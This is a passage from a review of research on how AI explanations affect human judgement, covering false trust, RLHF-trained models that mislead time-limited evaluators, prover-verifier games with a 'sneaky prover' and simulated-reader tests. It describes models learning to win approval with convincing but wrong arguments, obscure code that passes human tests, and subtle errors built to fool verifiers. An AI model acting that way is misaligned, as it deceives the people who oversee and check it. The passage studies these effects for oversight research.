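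(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4) ≈ 0.95.

If only half of the statements are true, the figure is 0.67. In both cases, the feeling gives the reader some information.

If an AI polishes its false statements until 80% of them feel easy too, the probability that an easy statement is true goes back to 90% in the first case and 50% in the second. The reader could have assumed those probabilities without reading anything. The feeling was a fair guide only because false statements usually felt harder to follow, and optimising for clarity removes that difference.

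People can adjust their shortcuts only after they learn that these have misled them. Nguyen notes that bridges fall down when the theory behind them is bad, whereas mistaken views about morality produce no such obvious failure. The drug schedule is between the two, because the committee will see the survival figures, but only after five years.

### Early studies of AI explanations

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion of explanatory depth among AI users. They showed people without technical training how much each factor had raised or lowered an AI's individual predictions, and left them to work out how the AI behaved in general. As with the zips, people thought they understood less after the researchers tested them.

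A year earlier, in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Zana Buçinca and colleagues examined which measures of explanations predicted how well people would make real decisions with an AI's help. People's ratings of trust and preference did not, and neither did simulatability tests, in which people predicted the AI's decisions. So even a test of understanding can be a poor guide if it differs from the real task.

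Both studies predate the language models that now write fluent explanations. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Mark Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that people who read a model's default explanations overestimated how accurate its answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. The gap between perceived and actual accuracy narrowed when the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's confidence.

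### Judging answers that one can't check

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether explanations help people tell when an AI is wrong. They recruited 125 high-school graduates online and showed each eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. An AI had answered four of the eight correctly and four incorrectly.

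For each problem, participants said whether they thought the AI's answer was correct. They earned a base payment of $3 and another 25 cents for every right judgement. Palod and colleagues randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- The answer alone.
- The answer with the *reasoning trace*, which is the text that the model, DeepSeek R1, generated before answering.
- The answer with a summary of that trace, which is closer to what most commercial systems show.
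- The answer with a one-sided explanation arguing that it was correct.
- The answer with a two-sided explanation, giving reasons why it might be correct and reasons why it might not.

A second model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations. For the one-sided ones, it was instructed to explain why the answer was correct, even if the answer was wrong. After each judgement, everyone who had seen an explanation also said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer.

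Palod and colleagues define *false trust* as the share of answers a person judged correct that are in fact wrong.

| What people saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted | False trust | Explanations they called helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | not asked |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
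| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

The paper concludes that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but the figures support this less firmly than the wording suggests.

People who saw the answer alone had the highest false trust, although according to the paper's introduction, traces and one-sided explanations increased it. False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so it can fall when people accept more wrong answers, if they also accept enough additional right ones. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people with no explanation would accept about 60 right ones and 54 wrong ones, so 47% of the answers they accepted would be wrong. With a one-sided explanation,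 they would accept 74 right ones and 58 wrong ones, so 44% would be wrong. A committee worried about approving a dangerous plan should care more about how many wrong answers people accept than about false trust.

Every kind of explanation lowered false trust below the level for the answer alone, although the paper says only the two-sided kind did. Two-sided explanations and summaries both led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but the summaries had a smaller effect. People who saw traces and people who saw two-sided explanations both got 60.4% of their judgements right, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only the answer.

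The groups were also small, and Palod and colleagues report no significance tests. With 25 people judging four right and four wrong answers each, each acceptance rate rests on at most 100 judgements. If the judgements were all independent, two conditions would have to differ by about 13 or 14 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Traces and one-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 and 13.6 points, which just passes this threshold. No difference for wrong answers passes it. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points and two-sided ones lowered it by 7.3, and even the 11.1-point difference between those two groups could be due to chance. Judgements by the same person are probably related, which would make all these estimates even less certain.

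The study is therefore good evidence that a persuasive explanation makes people accept more answers, but weak evidence about which explanations protect them from wrong ones. Palod and colleagues cite two studies that make the worry about wrong answers more credible. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree with an AI more often whether or not it was right. In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found the same for language models, though people relied less on incorrect answers when they were shown sources or inconsistencies in the explanation.

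### The most helpful explanation

The results on helpfulness are more directly relevant to a reward for comprehension, because the helpfulness question measured felt understanding. In 83% of cases, people said that a one-sided explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, a higher share than for any other kind of explanation. But DeepSeek V3 had written those explanations from only the problem and DeepSeek R1's answer, without access to R1's reasoning. People gave the lowest ratings to the reasoning traces, which R1 had produced on its way to the answer. Even a trace may not accurately record what happens inside a model, though, so neither kind of text was certain to show people how R1 reached its answer.

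One can also calculate from the published percentages how often people called an explanation helpful when the answer was right and when it was wrong. The figures are about 84% and 82% for one-sided explanations, 62% and 51% for traces, and 76% and 69% for two-sided explanations. These differences are again too small to be certain of. But people liked one-sided explanations best, and liked them nearly as well when they defended a wrong answer, so choosing explanations by that rating would have barely favoured those attached to right answers.

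When people called a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. With two-sided explanations, people were more accurate when they found the explanation helpful (64.0%) than when they didn't (50.9%). Feeling helped may therefore be a better guide when the reader has seen both sides. However, participants rated each explanation after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

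### What two-sided explanations offer

The two-sided format is still promising, because a reader can compare the quality of the two cases. In one example, the AI had correctly evaluated an integral. The case for its answer set out a valid calculation. The case against mostly listed possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of ½ or getting a sign wrong, without showing that the AI had made any of them. A reader who couldn't do the calculation might still notice that the case against was weaker.

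The benefit seems to depend on what the reader already knows. People who thought they might solve a problem given more time judged 64.0% of answers correctly with two-sided explanations, compared with 47.4% with the answer alone. But people who said they already knew the solution did better with the answer alone, judging 80.0% correctly, compared with 61.5% with two-sided explanations. Some of them may have abandoned a correct view after reading the second list. These figures come from subgroups, so they could easily change in a larger study.

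Two-sided explanations also lead people to reject more right answers, which matters more when the AI is usually right. Suppose an AI gets 950 of 1,000 answers right and people accept answers at the same rates as in the study. Compared with one-sided explanations, two-sided ones would prevent five or six wrong acceptances and cause about 60 extra rejections of right answers. They would be worth using only if accepting a wrong answer did at least about eleven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could well be true of a drug schedule that kills frail patients, but it is less likely for homework. People would probably accept more answers from an AI they knew to be reliable, so the real rates would differ.

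### Higher ratings without a test

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) studied charts that are meant to show why an AI made a prediction but can be hard to read. One uses coloured patches on a photograph of a circuit board to show where an AI suspects a defect. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, write a short explanation of each chart. They then showed 128 people seven charts, once with the explanations and once without, in random order.

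Participants used five-point scales to rate the statement "I understand how the model works" and another about trust in the model's prediction. The explanations raised the average rating of understanding by 0.35 points, from 3.61 to 3.96, and that of trust by 0.26 points, from 3.76 to 4.01. Both increases were highly statistically significant. The rating of understanding rose for all seven charts, and the results were similar among the 75 people who had passed every attention and honesty check. In an earlier study with 63 other people and an older model, the increases were 0.43 for understanding and 0.30 for trust.

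The researchers did not test comprehension. They did not ask participants to say what a chart meant, predict what the AI would do with a new circuit board or spot a faulty prediction. In the selection model's terms, F rose by 0.35, but nobody knows how much of the increase was U and how much was P.

Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text could have helped people understand the charts, or that its logical tone could have given them an illusion of understanding. Some real learning seems likely. For the circuit board, the text explained that yellow marked the regions that most influenced the AI's assessment, which is true and useful to someone who has never seen such a chart. People who seldom used tools for explaining AI also gained more, as one would expect if the text taught them something, though beginners may also be the easiest to impress.

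Some of the text gave readers reasons to trust the AI that had little to do with how it worked. The researchers had told GPT-5.6 Sol to include any relevant improvements in accuracy, so its explanation of the circuit board chart mentioned that such charts had helped inspectors raise their rate of detecting defects from 82% to 93%. Ratings of understanding also rose most for this chart, by 0.53 points. The study can't show whether the statistic contributed to that rise, because nobody saw the explanation without it.

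In a statistical analysis, the rise in perceived understanding accounted for nearly all of the rise in trust, which fits the idea that people trust an AI more because they feel they understand it. But the researchers measured both with ratings from the same people and did not vary perceived understanding separately, so they say the analysis doesn't establish cause. If that idea is right, an illusion of understanding is more dangerous, because people who wrongly feel they understand a system will also trust it more. Truss and colleagues recommend that designers in high-stakes settings add comprehension checks, test whether people can detect errors, and measure how much people rely on the AI.

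### Explanations that nobody had optimised

None of these researchers optimised their explanations against the measure they were using. Palod and colleagues showed people what DeepSeek V3 wrote when asked. Truss and colleagues did refine their instructions to the model, but by comparing its output with experts' explanations, not with participants' ratings. The experiments therefore measure how far felt and tested understanding differ when nobody is trying to widen the gap. They can't show how much the gap would grow if developers trained a model on either kind of understanding.

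Palod and colleagues speculate that one-sided explanations are so persuasive because developers had already used RLHF to train the language models to produce satisfying responses. They didn't compare these explanations with ones from a model without that training, so the idea remains untested.

In their results, people rated one-sided explanations the most helpful of the four kinds, but also accepted wrong answers most often when given them. Selecting explanations by helpfulness ratings would therefore favour the one-sided kind, while selecting by how accurately people judged the answers would produce a tie between reasoning traces and two-sided explanations. With four options and such small groups, this pattern could be a coincidence.

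## Experiments that train models to convince people or to be checkable

In 2024, two research teams trained language models using stand-ins for human judgement, then had people judge what the models wrote. One team rewarded outputs that people were likely to approve, and the other rewarded solutions that a much smaller model could check.

### Training a model to win approval

Earlier researchers had mostly shown models gaming automatic scores, or had deliberately made models deceptive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) investigated whether ordinary RLHF would lead a model to mislead people without anyone intending it.

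They used two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic puzzle. The researchers knew which outputs were right because readers with no time limit had already established the answers to the reading questions, and each puzzle came with about 34 tests.

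The paper distinguishes three rewards. R* is 1 if an output is correct and 0 if it isn't. R_human is 1 if a person with limited time thinks the output is correct. R_train is a cheap imitation of R_human, and training maximises it because asking people about every output would cost too much. Wen and colleagues tried three versions of R_train:

- A task-specific reward model for reading, which imitated people's verdicts on arguments of the same kind.
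- A general reward model for reading, which learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models and pick the better one.
- A rule for programming, which gave a program 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its puzzle.

The programming rule came from a pilot study in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. The rule's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63). The correlation between true correctness and evaluators' verdicts was only 0.49.

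For the main study, the team hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python well. The readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
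|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF hardly changed how often the models were right. With the general reward, correctness fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4. When evaluators judged answers from the model trained with the task-specific reward, they were less accurate than random guessing.

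The evaluators tried as hard as before. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the readers and for nine of the ten students. With so few students, the programming result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

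Before training, the reading model often argued for a wrong answer by contradicting itself or inventing irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, it argued consistently for one side and invented more convincing evidence, such as official-looking statistics. The programming model began to write code that was harder to read. In one example, its program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. Evaluators could easily find the error in the earlier program because it was neatly divided into parts. The new program's nested loops were hard to follow, so evaluators resorted to writing simple tests, and it passed them all because training had prepared it for the kind of test that people write.

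Wen and colleagues also tried to detect misleading programs from the model's internal activity. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF model. One possible reason is that the RLHF model contained nothing resembling an intention to mislead, because training had simply reinforced whatever passed evaluation.

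### The same training with a perfect reward

As a control, the team trained models on R* itself, which gives reward only for a correct answer or a program that passes every test. People then judged outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell. People approved wrong outputs far less often than after training on R_train.

The optimisation method and the tasks were the same, so the imperfect reward seems to be the main cause. This fits Lang and colleagues' analysis, in which ratings are inaccurate because the rater doesn't see everything that matters.

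The control's results are more reassuring for programming than for reading. Evaluators of the programs became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. On the reading task, the reward didn't encourage good arguments, so the arguments were generally unconvincing and many evaluators chose "unsure". Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as not approving, which lowers the number of wrong outputs approved even if evaluators can't tell right from wrong. Training with a perfect reward for correctness made the model's answers more accurate but gave readers little help in judging them.

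### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. They report that the reward model for the reading task was never given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text. In nearly nine out of ten training examples, the software also cut the answering model's input so short that it was of little use. A model trained under these conditions has few ways to improve its answers, but it can still learn to sound convincing.

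Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults in one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward, and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimising for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and add that this has happened in commercial systems. A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, reports that Wen defended the set-up as realistic, but the commenter wasn't persuaded.

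The reading result is now weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which the reward model normally has access to whatever the answer is based on. It is still informative about cases where the reward model lacks that access. In the experiment, a model was trained to sound right by a reward model without access to the evidence, and its arguments then misled people who had the evidence but only three minutes to consult it. A health committee that rates briefings without reading the trial records is in much the same position as that reward model.

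Nobody has rerun the programming experiment. A missing passage can't explain its result, because the programming task has no passage, but Chandna and colleagues discuss problems with that set-up too. The result is also less surprising than the reading result, because a reward for passing two easy tests favours programs that pass easy tests, and the evaluators wrote easy tests.

### The prover-verifier game

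The second team, at OpenAI, trained the judge as well as the model it judged. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used grade-school maths problems. They call a solution *legible* if a reader can follow it well enough to spot any mistake.

The researchers first trained a model only on whether its final answers were right. It became very accurate, but its solutions got longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution were slower and less accurate than they were with solutions from before this training. Rewarding only correctness can therefore make solutions harder for people to check, even when the reward is always accurate.

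The remedy was a game between two models. The *prover* writes solutions, and the *verifier*, a much smaller model, scores how likely each one is to be correct. Before each problem, the prover receives an instruction to play one of two roles, the *helpful prover* or the *sneaky prover*. In both roles it must write a solution that the verifier will accept, but the helpful prover's solution must be correct and the sneaky prover's must be wrong.

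A round of the game goes as follows:

1. The verifier trains on a set of solutions, half of them right and half wrong, and learns to score the right ones higher. In the first round, all of these come from the untrained prover.
2. The prover trains against that verifier in both roles. Its scores rise until the sneaky prover's wrong solutions look as convincing to the verifier as the helpful prover's right ones.
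3. The researchers start again with fresh copies of both models. The new verifier's training set now includes solutions from earlier rounds, so it sees the tricks that fooled its predecessors, labelled as wrong.

The reward in step 2 depends on V′, a solution's score minus the average score of the solutions in its batch:

- If V′ is positive and the solution suits the role, the reward is V′.
- If V′ is positive but the solution doesn't suit the role, the reward is −V′.
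- If V′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1.

A helpful prover loses points for a convincing wrong solution and for a correct one that the verifier scores as less convincing than average.

Kirchner and colleagues also analyse an idealised game in which the verifier commits to a standard first and the provers respond as well as they can. They prove that a stable outcome exists exactly when the helpful prover's solutions can all be correct and accepted while the verifier rejects every wrong solution that anyone could write. The proof doesn't guarantee that real models will reach this outcome, so the researchers had to test how closely training approached it.

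The sneaky prover's mistakes became more subtle over the rounds. In an early example, it rambled about the seller's relatives when asked how many of 120 glasses of lemonade remained after someone sold 60% of them. In a later one, two flatmates had to share the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet of wall. The prover set out every step clearly but gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so its answer had the flatmates buying four cans of paint instead of three and paying $100 each instead of $75.

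### Why the game needs a cheat

In Wen and colleagues' experiments, R_train never changed, so any weakness in it could be exploited throughout training. The sneaky prover is trained to find such weaknesses in the verifier so that the next verifier can learn to resist them. In the trade-off model, each round should reduce k, the verifier's response to polish.

To test whether this worked, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers solely to fool the verifier. Verifiers from later rounds generally took longer to fool. When the verifier's initial training had used a hundredth as much computing power as the prover's, no attack succeeded after the first round within 8,000 training steps. With a thousandth, some attacks kept succeeding until the fifth round. The researchers acknowledge that they tried only a few kinds of attack.

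Under an alternative reward that put playing the right role ahead of being convincing, the helpful and sneaky provers developed such different styles that a tiny classifier could tell them apart. A verifier could then do well by recognising the sneaky prover's style, without learning to find errors. Under the main reward, the two styles also diverged in early rounds, but by the last round the classifier could do little better than guessing.

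The verifier also has to be the right size relative to the prover. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten thousand times smaller. When the two were the same size, the verifier didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes too easily.

This training method depends on an answer key. The researchers could label the paint solution as wrong because they knew each flatmate owed $75. Nobody has an answer key for a new drug schedule, so a misleading briefing would enter the next verifier's training set with the wrong label or none. Kirchner and colleagues hope that training on problems with known answers will carry over to other subjects, but they used only one dataset and didn't test this.

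### What happened when people did the checking

In the main human study, 75 people made 15,983 judgements of solutions from different stages of training, with 45 seconds for each. The researchers left out four people who did no better than chance, and problems on which the model's sampled solutions were all correct or all wrong.

People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on, although the prover wasn't trained on human judgements. By the end, they checked its solutions only about as well as they had checked the untrained model's, but the solutions were right much more often.

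The evidence about the sneaky prover is weaker. People became worse at judging its solutions over the rounds, although they still caught a comparatively large share of the errors. This result comes from a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed. Only ten people took part, with a minute per solution, and they saw the rounds in order over about a month. Tiredness could explain the decline, although practice should have made them better at the later rounds.

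The pilot also included a version of the game without roles, in which the prover maximised the verifier's score. Verifiers became harder to fool in that version too, but people's accuracy did not change significantly. This suggests that the roles help human readers, but the study's flaws make the comparison unreliable.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model.

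Whether legibility justifies losing that much accuracy depends on how much better people can check the legible solutions. In a made-up example, people might accept 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones from the legible model, but 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones from the illegible model.

| For every 100 problems | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
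|---|---|---|---|
| Legible model, 60% accurate | 54 | 8 | 13% |
| Illegible model, 80% accurate | 56 | 10 | 15% |
| Legible model with no tax, 80% accurate | 72 | 4 | 5% |

People are much better at checking the legible model's answers, but twice as many of those answers are wrong, which cancels most of the benefit here.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their experiment overstated the tax. Their prover had to use the same text to work out an answer and to justify it, so it couldn't reason in whatever way worked best. They suggested having one model find the answer and another write it up. They also worried that pressure on a model's written reasoning might teach it to hide its intentions.

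### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee tried a version of that suggestion. They first trained a *solver* only to get answers right, then left it unchanged. A second model, the *translator*, turned the solver's working into a solution that was easier to check. As in the original game, the translator had two roles. In the faithful role, it had to argue convincingly for whatever answer the solver gave. In the sneaky role, it was told the true answer and had to argue convincingly for a wrong one.

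The solver answered 57.0% of 1,024 new maths problems correctly, and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, or on about one problem fewer. When Kim and Lee trained a prover with their own version of the ordinary game, it scored 22.3%. That drop in accuracy is far larger than the one in the OpenAI experiment, probably in part because Kim and Lee used smaller models and changed the training procedure. They also point out that their ordinary prover had no space to reason before writing its proof, which could have caused much of the loss.

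The separation removes the tax almost by design, since the translator's final answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee report that the solutions generally became shorter and better structured over the rounds. They leave a human study to future work, so it is unclear whether the translations help anyone.

One of their examples gives reason for doubt. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. By the eighth round, the faithful and sneaky translators both write that the library lent 42 books yesterday and 126 today. Their solutions differ only in the last line, where the faithful translator gives the correct total, 168, without showing the addition that would justify it, and the sneaky translator gives 126. An adult can still spot the right total, but a missing step in a survival analysis would be harder to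 fill in.

"Faithful" also has a narrow meaning here. The instructions tell the translator to follow the solver's reasoning, but the reward compares only their final answers, so the translator could write a tidy argument unrelated to how the solver reached its answer. When the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems, the faithful translator writes up the wrong answer. The training reward discourages it from making such answers too convincing, but doing so again requires an answer key. Nobody has measured whether people would notice these errors more easily in the translation than in the solver's own working.

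### Whether weaker models can use stronger models' reasoning

Most developers don't train their models to be legible. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) examines how legible models are anyway, using 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 openly available models. The models were solving problems from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and the logic section of the American law school entrance exam.

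Their measure, *transfer utility*, is how often a weak model gets the right answer when it finishes a problem from part of a strong model's trace. They give the weak model the first few per cent of the trace, then longer and longer portions, and average the results over all the portions. A trace that skips steps gives the weak model less to build on.

The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems but came eleventh out of twelve on transfer utility. The paper reports a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility and concludes that there is a trade-off between them. In the published rankings, however, the correlation between the two sets of ranks is only about −0.17, which for twelve models is compatible with no relationship. Some accurate models also ranked high on transfer. Kimi-K2-Thinking was third on accuracy and first on transfer, and DeepSeek-R1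 was fourth on accuracy and third on transfer. The rankings show that an accurate model isn't necessarily legible, but they don't show that greater accuracy has to make a model less legible.

Roytburg and colleagues also asked weak models to judge whether traces were right or wrong. In mathematics, the weak models raised fewer false alarms about traces from models with high transfer utility, even after the researchers allowed for trace length, and they caught more of the errors. In logic, they raised fewer false alarms but didn't catch more errors. In science, the benefit disappeared after allowing for length. A weak model can check a line of algebra by redoing it, but it can't confirm a chemistry fact it never learned. The nurse on the health committee has the same difficulty when a briefing relies on pharmacology she doesn't know, even if it sets out the steps clearly.

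The paper found almost no relationship between transfer utility and the scores that three reward models gave to correct traces, so training on such scores probably wouldn't make reasoning easier for a weak model to use. None of the twelve models in the study was trained for transfer utility, so we don't know how well the measure would work as a training target. A model trained on it could raise its score by stating the answer early. The researchers checked that this didn't explain their rankings, but the models they ranked weren't rewarded for doing it. They also have a second measure that penalises early answers. The study didn't test human readers, and what helps a small language model may not help a person.

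### Which rewards helped people judge

The experiments that included people used three kinds of reward.

| What training rewarded | What supplied the reward | Effect on people's judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Looking right | A model of people's preferences, or two easy tests | More errors, though one of the three results failed to replicate |
| Being right | An answer key | More errors in maths, better calibration in programming, and many "unsure" verdicts in reading |
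| Being right and convincing a small verifier | An answer key, and a verifier that had trained on cheats | Fewer errors over the rounds, until people did as well as with the untrained model |

The third reward gave the best result, but the studies being compared used different models, tasks and time limits. Grade-school maths is also unusually easy to check, because each step is short and a reader can redo it. The same method might help much less with an argument about a long passage.

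None of the three rewards came directly from people during training. Human judgements shaped the reward models in the reading task, and the programming reward was a rule based on a pilot study. The maths experiment used a small language model in place of a human reader, and its judgements happened to carry over to people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution.

### Checking an answer and understanding it

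Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explanation. An explanation describes how a model reasoned, whether or not it reasoned correctly, while a legible solution lets a reader confirm that the answer is right, however the model found it. They add that in high-stakes settings, being correct matters more than being understood.

Checking an answer also takes less than understanding it, under the working definition. Someone can confirm that 42 + 126 = 168 without seeing why the question calls for addition. The people in these experiments judged each output, and some wrote a reason or designed a test for a program. Neither study measured whether they could solve a new problem, predict what would happen if one of the numbers changed, or say what would change their mind.

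Checking is enough for some purposes, such as telling the health authority whether the AI added up the survival figures correctly. The statistician can do this from a legible calculation without understanding the disease. To approve the plan, the committee must also decide whether the AI calculated the right thing. A briefing could show, in short and correct steps, that five-year survival rises among patients who complete the course. A verifier trained against sneaky provers would accept every step because the calculation contains no error, but the committee would still have to ask what happened to the patients who didn't complete the course.

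## Replacing the person with a simulated reader

Kirchner and colleagues used a small language model as the reader in their maths experiment, just as tutoring software can practise on a simulated student. Researchers make such substitutions mainly because training needs far more judgements than people can supply. For *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) spent four months collecting 21,263 judgements from 2,452 volunteers, or about four for each explanation. They then trained a model that went through about 1,130 texts three times, writing eight explanations for each text on each pass, or about 27,000 in total. Collecting four human judgements on each would have taken about 20 months at the same pace, and training would have had to pause at every step to wait for them.

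Human evaluation is expensive even when no model is being trained. Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that it takes so much time and money that researchers often check only a small sample of the explanations they generate.

### Scoring an explanation by prediction

Researchers who use simulated readers often give them a test of simulatability. In its basic form, the test has four steps:

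1. Show the reader some inputs, the model's output for each, and explanations of those outputs.
2. Take the explanations away.
3. Show the reader new inputs and ask what the model will output for each one.
4. Give a comparison group the same examples and the same test, but no explanations.

The explanations' score is the difference between the two groups:

score = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

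Suppose a hospital uses an AI to sort patients into "suitable" and "unsuitable" for a new drug. Ten nurses study 20 of its decisions with explanations, and ten others study the same decisions without them. Each nurse then predicts the AI's decisions on 20 new patients. If the first group gets 15 right on average and the second gets 13, the explanations score 15/20 − 13/20 = 0.10. The first group's accuracy alone, 0.75, would make the explanations look much more useful than they are, because nurses can predict most of the decisions from what they already know about medicine.

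In a variant called *counterfactual simulation*, the reader sees an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version of that input. A nurse might read why the AI rejected a 78-year-old with weak kidneys, then predict what it would have decided if his kidneys had been healthy.

### Readers that already know the answer

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) gave the basic test to four language models, which served as simulated readers. The models to be explained were classifiers that sorted short texts, for example biographies by occupation or film reviews by whether they were favourable. In each run, a reader could study 20 texts with the classifier's answers, then had to predict the classifier's answers on 20 more.

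The researchers tried three kinds of explanation. Some listed the words that had most influenced the classifier, some gave a written reason, and some described the broader concepts it had learned, such as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" for dentists. The researchers also ran the test without explanations, and again without explanations or examples. In that last version, the simulated reader was given only the task and the class names, so it had no information about the classifier.

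Even then, readers scored above 0.7 on several of the datasets. This is higher than it sounds, because the researchers had chosen the texts so that the classifier was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. A reader that always gives the true label agrees with the classifier whenever it is right and never when it is wrong, so it scores 0.5. In general, if a reader matches a share *a* of the classifier's right answers and a share *b* of its wrong ones, then

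accuracy = (a + b) / 2

Since *a* can't exceed 1, an accuracy of 0.7 requires *b* to be at least 0.4. This means the readers made at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, even though they had never seen it make one.

Poché and colleagues think the readers mostly solved the classification task themselves. When the task was hard, the readers probably went wrong in the same places as the classifier. For example, a surgeon's biography that dwells on running a clinic could lead both the readers and the classifier to answer "physician". When the task was easy, the readers' accuracy at predicting the classifier's answers fell to what one would expect if they had simply given the true labels. On one set of film reviews, every reader gave the true label more than 90% of the time even without examples, but agreed with the classifier on only 45% to 53% of the reviews.

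Adding explanations changed little. For three of the four readers, concept descriptions helped most, typically raising accuracy by one to three percentage points. The fourth and weakest reader did worse with explanations than without. The content of an explanation mattered surprisingly little. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method produced the sensible description of dentists quoted above. Another produced only the explanation that words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" counted against someone being a dentist. Both methods scored 0.712. Telling the readers to reproduce the classifier's answers even if they disagreed generally lowered their accuracy.

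The gains were clearest for texts labelled with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance. Readers found these labels harder to guess, so information about the classifier was more useful to them.

Poché and colleagues acknowledge that these observations do not prove that the readers ignored the explanations. The explanations may have contained little information that was new to the readers. The readers were also fairly small models, with at most 15 billion parameters, and answered without reasoning first. Larger models might use explanations better, though they would also be better at solving the task without them.

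### An answer hidden in the explanation

An obvious way to stop readers from solving the task is to hide the class names. Readers then have to sort biographies into "Class 0", "Class 1" and "Class 2", and can learn what those labels mean only from the examples and explanations. An earlier version of the test, which Poché helped design, hid the names in this way.

Poché and colleagues showed that hiding the class names creates another shortcut. They added a fake explanation method that described each class by its own name, so the explanation for Class 0 was "surgeon". This doesn't describe how the classifier recognises surgeons, but it lets the reader go back to sorting biographies by occupation. With the fake explanations, the reader's average accuracy was 0.138 higher than with no explanation and 0.022 higher than with the best real method. When the class names were visible, the fake explanations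 changed accuracy by only 0.002.

Removing the names from the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because a synonym or description also reveals the class. "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" is a reasonable account of what the classifier looks for, but the reader can also tell from it which class contains the dentists. So some of the real methods' success may have come from revealing the names.

Poché and colleagues recommend that researchers who use simulated readers should:

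- include many of the model's mistakes in the test, since these are where its behaviour differs from the right answer
- include a fake method that only gives away the labels, and check that real methods beat it
- use several simulated readers, preferably capable ones, and report the results for each
- repeat the test often enough to get stable results, and report how large the effects are as well as whether they are significant
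- choose new or difficult tasks that a reader can't easily solve from what it already knows.

### How closely simulated readers match people

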